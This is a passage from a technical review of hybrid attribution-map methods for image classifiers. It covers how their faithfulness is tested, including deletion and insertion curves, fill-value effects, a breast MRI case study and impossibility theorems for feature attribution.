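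These rules come with guarantees, but only under two assumptions. One is that the rankings are independent. The other is a noise model, which says that every ranking $\pi$ is a distorted copy of a true ranking $\pi^*$, and that larger distortions are exponentially less likely:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto \exp\big[-\gamma\, d(\pi, \pi^*)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between the two rankings, and $\gamma$ determines how quickly the probability falls.

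Xu and colleagues acknowledge that explanations of one network are never independent. To see how much this matters, they trained separate networks on separate parts of the data and combined their explanations. The results were about the same as for networks trained on the same data. But the experiment varied the networks, not the methods, and closely related methods such as guided backpropagation and deconvolution can make the same mistake on any network.

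They consider the noise model more important, and propose a filter that keeps only methods which fit it:

1. Take the top $n$ explanations and combine them with one of the voting rules.
2. For each image, measure the distance between every individual ranking and the combined one, which stands in for the unknown true ranking.
3. Check with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard comparison of two distributions, whether these distances fit the exponential model.
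4. Use the smallest $n$ that passes.

The experiments tested ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet and three sets of medical images. The table shows the results for ResNet-18 on ImageNet after the 20 top-ranked patches of each image were replaced with the dataset's average colour. Each pair gives fidelity first and consistency second, and lower is better for both. The paper defines fidelity as the fall in performance and consistency as the share of predictions that change, but treating lower scores as better makes sense only if they measure the performance that remains after masking and the share of predictions that stay the same.

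| Combination | All ten methods | Filtered methods |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.37, 0.45 | – |
| Borda count | 0.35, 0.43 | 0.31, 0.37 |
| Reciprocal rank fusion | 0.37, 0.45 | 0.30, 0.37 |
| Schulze method | 0.39, 0.47 | 0.31, 0.37 |
| Kemeny–Young | 0.35, 0.42 | 0.32, 0.43 |

The best single explanation scored 0.34 on both fidelity and consistency. Without the filter, every combination scored worse. With the filter, all four voting rules had better fidelity than the best single explanation but worse consistency. The choice of voting rule mattered less than the filter, since the filtered fidelity scores differed by only 0.02.

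On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images, the filtered combinations scored best on both measures. The Borda count, for instance, reached 0.49 and 0.55, compared with 0.52 and 0.59 for the best single explanation. But the filtered combinations were less robust to one kind of noise, in which random pixels turn black or white. This noise worsened their fidelity by 0.066 to 0.099, compared with 0.033 for the best single explanation.

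The paper doesn't specify the score that determines the "top" candidates in the first step of the filter, and the interpretation of the gain depends on that score. If the ranking uses fidelity on the same images, the filter mainly removes poor methods, and the combination would probably improve even if the noise model were irrelevant. Mahlau and Nolde also saw an improvement when they left out their weakest maps. A comparison with a combination of the best two, three or four methods, chosen without the statistical test, would show whether the gain comes from removing poor methods or from the noise model.

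The test also measures distances from the combined ranking rather than the true one, and closely related methods will lie near their own consensus whether or not they are right. The noise model gives the probability of each individual ranking, but there are more rankings at middling distances than at very small ones. With three patches, for example, one ranking matches the true order and two differ from it by one swap of neighbours. So if the test compares the distances directly with an exponential curve, it checks a different condition from the one the voting rules assume.

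## How to test whether a hybrid improves on its parts

Nobody knows the correct attribution map for an ordinary photograph. If the photograph shows a dog on grass, a person can outline the dog, but the network may have relied on the grass, and the map is meant to show which one it used. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore treats most scores for attribution methods as rough comparisons between methods, not as measures of absolute quality. Any claim that a hybrid beats its components rests on such comparisons and depends on how the test works.

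### Removing pixels instead of checking an answer

The most common tests of faithfulness are deletion and insertion, which remove or restore the highest-scoring pixels first and plot how quickly the class score falls or rises. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, define the area under the insertion curve in a form that amounts to

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} s(x_{1:i})$$

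where $x_{1:i}$ shows only the $i$ highest-scoring of the $d$ pixels and $s$ is the class score. By convention, removed pixels become zero in the deletion test and blurred in the insertion test.

The two curves can disagree. Suppose a face detector needs one visible eye and ignores the nose.

| Order of the parts | Score after inserting 1, 2, 3 parts | Score after deleting 1, 2, 3 parts |
|---|---|---|
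| Eye, eye, nose | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Eye, nose, eye | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Nose, eye, eye | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |

Insertion gives the first two orders the same score, and deletion gives the last two the same score.

Both curves use only the order of the pixels, but infidelity also uses the values on the map. For a random change $I$ that one subtracts from the image, its formula is

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^{\top} I - [\,s(x) - s(x - I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

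Here $\phi$ contains the map's scores per unit of change. For example, suppose a linear network has the score $3x_1 + 2x_2$ and both pixels are 1. Map A gives the pixels scores of 2.4 and 2.6, and map B gives them 30 and 20. When one pixel is removed at a time, the infidelity is 0.36 for A and 526.5 for B. But B does better on the deletion test because it ranks the stronger pixel first.

Such reversals also occur outside these special cases. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) compare infidelity with two criteria from research on text. Sufficiency measures how much the class probability falls when only the selected parts remain, and comprehensiveness measures how much it falls when those parts are removed. They prove that any two of the three criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.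 They argue that the word "faithful" doesn't specify what information an explanation gives about the model or which comparisons are relevant to it, so the choice of test has to depend on the explanation's purpose.

Infidelity is a fair test for a hybrid that averages maps that each sum to the same output difference, but for a hybrid that multiplies two maps, only tests of how it ranks its values make sense.

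All these tests run the network on damaged images, so the class score may fall because of the damage rather than the lost information. ROAR (remove and retrain) avoids this by removing the top-ranked pixels from the training images and training a new network on the altered images. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) recall in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* that several attribution methods did little better in this test than a random ranking of pixels. However, the new network may learn to use other evidence, such as one eye when the other has been removed, and the result then shows what the data contain rather than what the original network used. ROAR also requires many training runs, 30 for a hybrid and five components tested at five levels of removal.

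ROAD (remove and debias) needs no retraining. It fills each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the hidden region harder to detect. The outline matters because a network can still recognise a dog from the shape of a blacked-out region.

### How the fill value favours some methods

Even for a linear network, the best map for the deletion test depends on what replaces the removed pixels. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proved that occlusion, gradient × input and integrated gradients are optimal when removed pixels become zero. When the test adds uniform noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal.

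Two tests can rank the same pixels differently and both be correct, because they measure different effects. Suppose a linear network has weights 1 and 3, and its input pixels have values 10 and 2. Setting each pixel to zero separately lowers the score by 10 for the first and 6 for the second, so the first matters more. Adding 0.5 to each pixel separately raises the score by 0.5 for the first and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more.

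Picard and colleagues found the same instability on ResNet50. They computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, and the ranking changed with the fill value. Insertion rankings were steadier, but worryingly, this was because about 80% of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. Insertion tests start with images that are almost entirely fill. Many of the fills also weren't neutral, since the network confidently classified images that contained nothing else.

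A deletion test that replaces pixels with zeros can give a hybrid an unfair advantage if one of its components is occlusion or SHAP with a zero baseline, because the test repeats the operation that produced the map. The test should therefore include at least one fill that no component uses.

Picard and colleagues propose a fill that depends on the network. They use a form of feature inversion, optimising an image until the input to the network's last layer is zero. This fill removed more information than standard fills and stayed closer to the training data. They advise against generated backgrounds when the network relies on the background as evidence. For example, if a network recognises a husky by the snow, the generator replaces the snow with more snow, so the evidence stays in the image.

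### The breast MRI study

Poolpol and colleagues measured how much these choices matter in a medical task. They trained a vision transformer, not a convolutional network, to sort breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested attribution methods on 116 scans. Two of the methods in the table, Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM, are themselves hybrids that combine class gradients with attention weights, which control how much information passes between parts of the image. Attention masking excludes a patch from the transformer's calculations instead of painting over it.

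The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better.

| Map | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

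With black patches, the best map beats a random order by only 0.009, and HiResCAM does worse than random. With attention masking, the best maps beat random by 0.176 and HiResCAM beats it by 0.095. The black value was far outside the range of pixel values in the scans, so it probably disrupted the network's output wherever it appeared. A researcher who used only black patches would conclude that none of these methods works.

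The ranking of the top two methods changes with the fill, as Poolpol and colleagues emphasise, but the 95% confidence intervals for Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap in every column. The study therefore gives no reason to prefer the combined method to Grad-CAM. The two also produced visibly different maps for scans without a lesion, so nearly equal scores do not mean that the explanations agree.

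Whether the maps were class-specific made a larger difference. Some attention-based methods produce one map for all classes, so for a fair comparison the researchers also averaged each gradient-based method's maps over the three classes. Under attention masking, Grad-CAM's deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, moving it from joint first to last, while Grad-SAM's hardly changed, from 0.412 to 0.403. The averaged maps also used absolute gradients, so averaging may not explain all of Grad-CAM's decline. A hybrid that adds Grad-CAM to a class-independent map could therefore score better simply because it includes information about the class being tested.

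Poolpol and colleagues name two further choices, patch size and whether to track the predicted or the true class, but they varied neither. The choice of class must matter here, because the predicted class was wrong for 43% of the scans. Patch size matters especially for hybrids meant to show fine detail. If a test ranks patches of 16 × 16 pixels by their average score, rearranging the 256 pixel scores within a patch does not change the result.

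### Images with a known answer

Synthetic data make it possible to test explanation maps without removing parts of the image. Researchers define a function that labels artificial images, train a network on those images and compare each map with the contributions defined by the function. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* did this in its experiment with circular and square frames, which produced the clearest case of a hybrid outperforming its parts. The experiment used so many training images because the comparison is fair only if the network has learned the function almost perfectly. Otherwise, a map that correctly explains the network could disagree with the function and be judged wrong.

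High accuracy does not fully establish that a network uses the intended method, since it can get the right answers in another way. A small network with weights set by hand would remove this doubt, but it would be less like the networks that people need to explain.

Synthetic images can also target the weaknesses of a particular combination. A test for a product of two maps should put part of the evidence outside the main object, where the coarse map would suppress it. A test for an average should include redundant parts and evidence against the class. A hybrid that does well on such images may still do poorly on photographs, but failure on them is strong evidence against it. Guided Grad-CAM did slightly worse than guided backpropagation alone on the computer-generated scenes of Arras and colleagues, where the relevant object was known.

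### Training on the test

We should expect a method tuned on one metric to win on that metric. In an extreme case, Møller and colleagues train a network to produce maps with the largest possible insertion area. At each training step, their program picks a random number $k$, shows the classifier only the $k$ highest-scoring pixels and adjusts the map so that the classifier's output stays close to the original. Selecting the top $k$ pixels is not differentiable, so the program adds random noise to the scores and uses a smooth approximation of the selection.

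The trained maps scored higher on insertion and deletion than competing methods, but training aimed to raise these scores, so this result is only weak evidence that the maps are good explanations. The paper's other tests are more informative. The maps did well on robustness to small image changes and passed the weight-randomisation test, and these are the most informative results because neither test involves removing pixels. The maps also did well on the size of the smallest set of pixels whose removal changes the prediction, but this measure is close to what the training rewarded.

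The same problem arises when the extra metrics resemble the first. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which learns an order of importance for image regions, adds three kinds of measure to deletion and insertion. All of them hide part of the image and check the classifier's accuracy or confidence, so the added measures provide little independent confirmation. *DeepFaith* (2025) puts ten faithfulness metrics into one framework and, as Shanklin and colleagues describe it, uses them to train an explainer. Training on all ten may produce a better map than training on one, but it leaves few faithfulness metrics for testing the result.

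The pathway rerouting in Zhang and McMillan's nested masks, which had the highest insertion scores in their comparison, shows that the danger is real.

### Too many settings to choose from

A hybrid has the settings of each component, plus those for combining them. The product of LRP and Grad-CAM, for example, has 120 versions when there are five thresholds, four blur widths, two forms of the LRP rule and three possible layers for Grad-CAM to choose from, compared with three versions for Grad-CAM alone.

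The more versions of a method are tested, the higher its best score is likely to be by luck alone. Suppose all versions are equally good and their test scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best of 120 hybrid versions will score 2.57 above the true value, and the best of three non-hybrid versions will score 0.85 above it. The hybrid will then appear better by 1.72 standard deviations when it is not. Real versions resemble one another, which reduces the effect, but it still favours the method with more settings.

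Choosing by eye is worse, because it gives no score to correct. A builder who expects the network to use the tumour will keep adjusting the threshold until the map shows the tumour. Shanklin and colleagues point to a related risk in legal settings, where companies can pick whichever explanation is hardest to contest.

### A fair comparison

A fair test tunes the hybrid and each of its component methods on one set of images, with the same number of trials each, and compares them on another set. If the tuning used the insertion metric, the comparison should rely mainly on other tests, such as synthetic images, infidelity or the response to a change of class. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several metrics in any case, because measures of faithfulness correlate only weakly with one another.

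Each single method should also get as much computing time as the hybrid. Estimates of Shapley values become less noisy with more samples, and gradient maps become smoother when averaged over a larger number of noisy copies of the image. If a hybrid takes 500 runs of the network, each single method should get 500 runs too. Otherwise the hybrid may score better only because it used more computation.

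A reasonable minimum is to test the hybrid on one plain network and one with skip connections, because results can vary with architecture. Composite LRP, for example, distinguished between classes much better on VGG-16 than on ResNet-50.

Another control, easy to run but rarely reported, is to replace each component in turn with a stand-in that contains no information about the network. An edge detector can replace the sharp map, and a blob in the centre of the image can replace the coarse one. If the hybrid's score hardly changes, that component contributed nothing the test could measure. The results should include the difference between hybrid and component on each image, with a confidence interval, because scores vary much more between images than between methods.

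Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution, including the baseline, the meaning of "absent" and the rule for passing relevance back through the network. For a hybrid, readers need these details for every component, along with the rule that combines the components.

### No free lunch for combined maps

Some theorems limit what any attribution map can achieve, so it helps to know whether a combination can avoid those limits. In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) treat an explanation as a simple model $g$, usually a linear one, that approximates the network $f$ near one input. They show that eight methods fit this description, including occlusion, Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input. These methods differ in which altered inputs count as "near" and in how they measure the error. Deconvolution,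 guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the description.

Their no-free-lunch theorem starts from the distance between the network and the whole class $\mathcal{G}$ of simple models:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\ \max_{x}\ \ell(f, g, x)$$

The quantity $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is the largest error $\ell$ that the best simple model makes anywhere. According to the theorem, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood, its error in some other neighbourhood is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

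The function $f(x) = |x|$, which two ReLU neurons can compute, is a small example. Between −1 and 1, every straight line differs from it by at least ½ at some point. The line $g(x) = x$ matches it exactly near 1 but is off by 2 at −1.

The theorem applies however $g$ was obtained, so it also covers combined heatmaps. An average of linear explanations is still linear, and so is a product if its scores are read as weights. But the result is weaker than its name suggests, because the neighbourhood where the explanation fails may be one that nobody cares about. Within a fixed neighbourhood, fitting a linear model directly gives the best linear explanation. A hybrid of heatmaps can at most match it, and is useful mainly as a compromise between several neighbourhoods.

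Adding logic rules enlarges $\mathcal{G}$, which can reduce the distance to zero, and the theorem then no longer applies. For example, no linear map reproduces the study-room classifier for every combination of objects, but two rules do. For a real network, the rule set might have to be nearly as complicated as the network.

Han and colleagues also tested their methods on tables of health and credit data. They altered the features that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. Occlusion, Kernel SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best when the features were set to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they were altered with random noise. Picard and colleagues proved the same split for linear models.

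### When an attribution is no better than a guess

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) ask whether a user can learn from an attribution how the network would respond to a small change in a feature. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the network's output and the baseline output. It is linear if, when the network is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

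The theorem makes two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user asks about, and the class of possible networks must be rich enough to bend freely outside that range. Ordinary ReLU networks are. Then, for any way of answering a yes-or-no question from the attribution alone,

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where each term is the rate of correct answers for the least favourable network. A coin toss does just as well.

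A one-dimensional example illustrates the proof. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Network A is $f(x) = x$. Network B's output rises from 0 to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls to 1 at $x = 1$. Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so a complete method gives both the score 1. But a slightly larger input raises A's output and lowers B's, so a positive score does not show that increasing the feature would raise the output.

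The guarantee fails in the worst case, but explanation methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with convolutional networks for digits, clothing and small colour photographs. SHAP, integrated gradients, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to random guessing. However, the experiment changed single pixels by up to 10% of their range, and few people use a heatmap to learn about one pixel. The theorem also covers groups of features, which the experiment did not test.

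Hybrids of complete and linear methods have the same limitation. If two such methods use the same baseline, their average is also complete and linear. Showing the maps separately does not help, because the proof constructs networks for which every complete and linear method gives the same score. A user who sees both SHAP and integrated gradients might still be unable to tell A from B.

The theorem does not cover other combinations, but that alone does not make them reliable. Occlusion is not complete, and deep Taylor decomposition is not linear, since it gives $x_1 - x_2$ the scores 2 and 0 at (3, 1). Replacing the input with zero changes the output by 1 in both A and B, so adding occlusion would not distinguish them. Adding the gradient would, because it is 1 for A and −1 for B. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this kind of question can be answered correctly using the gradient for sufficiently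 small changes.

For larger changes, they propose running the network repeatedly on the altered inputs. For 10 features and a network whose output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This is slow, but it tests what the user wants to know rather than something related.

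Later theorems show how much depends on the assumptions. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that a gradient at one point gives no information about a function's class labels elsewhere if the function may be any polynomial, but narrows the possibilities if the function's gradients are smooth and bounded. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) finds that scores for single features can fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, while scores for whole groups can succeed. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Ensembles are one of the two kinds of design it allows, but they must also give up one of the three properties.

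### Three maps side by side

The simplest hybrid shows the maps side by side. Each map keeps its own scale and meaning, but the reader has to combine them. McGonagle, Farrelly and Curran (2026), in *Explainable AI*, took this approach to brain tumours. They trained a convolutional network on slices of MRI scans and placed the original image and its Grad-CAM, LRP and SHAP maps in one figure. They report that the combination has greater explanatory power than the single methods.

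Their measurements do not test that claim. The paper gives the network's accuracy (91.24%), precision (0.961) and recall (0.862), none of which depends on the maps. Accuracy rose from 84.76% because of changes to the network and its training. The evidence for the explanations is a handful of figures, which the researchers interpret themselves. They report no deletion, insertion or infidelity score, no test with readers and no scored comparison between one map and three.

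The interpretation also cannot be proved wrong, because the researchers accept either result. They take it as confirmation when the three maps highlight the same place in a slice with a clear tumour, and as a sign that the network is uncertain when the maps disagree in a slice with a barely visible tumour. The network was uncertain about the second slice, but this was already clear from its tumour probability of 0.507. Different attribution methods also disagree about confident predictions, so disagreement alone does not show that a network is uncertain.

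A second problem with that slice is how the paper summarises its SHAP values. It states that 14.03% supported a tumour and 85.97% opposed it, although the network narrowly chose "tumour". If these percentages count pixels, they can mislead because they don't reflect the size of each pixel's value. One pixel with +9 outweighs nine pixels with −0.5 each, even though 90% of the values are negative.

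The researchers could have gathered better evidence from the dataset's expert outlines of every tumour by measuring how much of each map, alone and in combination, fell inside them. They could also have used the maps to examine the 376 tumours the network missed. Instead, they attributed 123 of these to poor image quality and assumed that the rest were partial tumours too faint to detect. The study shows that three maps can be presented together and may suggest different questions to a radiologist, but not that they explain the network better than one map does. The researchers also warn that clinicians may find the combination too complex.

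Only a study with readers could settle whether a hybrid improves on its parts. The bird experts who judged CoReX's explanations ranked a heatmap with a sentence above either one alone, but their preference doesn't show that they understood the network better. A controlled study would randomly assign radiologists to see one heatmap or three, then ask them to predict the network's answer on new scans or to spot its mistakes. Researchers should also record the radiologists' time and confidence, since three maps can make people more confident without making them more accurate. A third group could see one real map and two from a network with random weights. If that group became just as confident as the group with three real maps, the added confidence would not come from information about the network.
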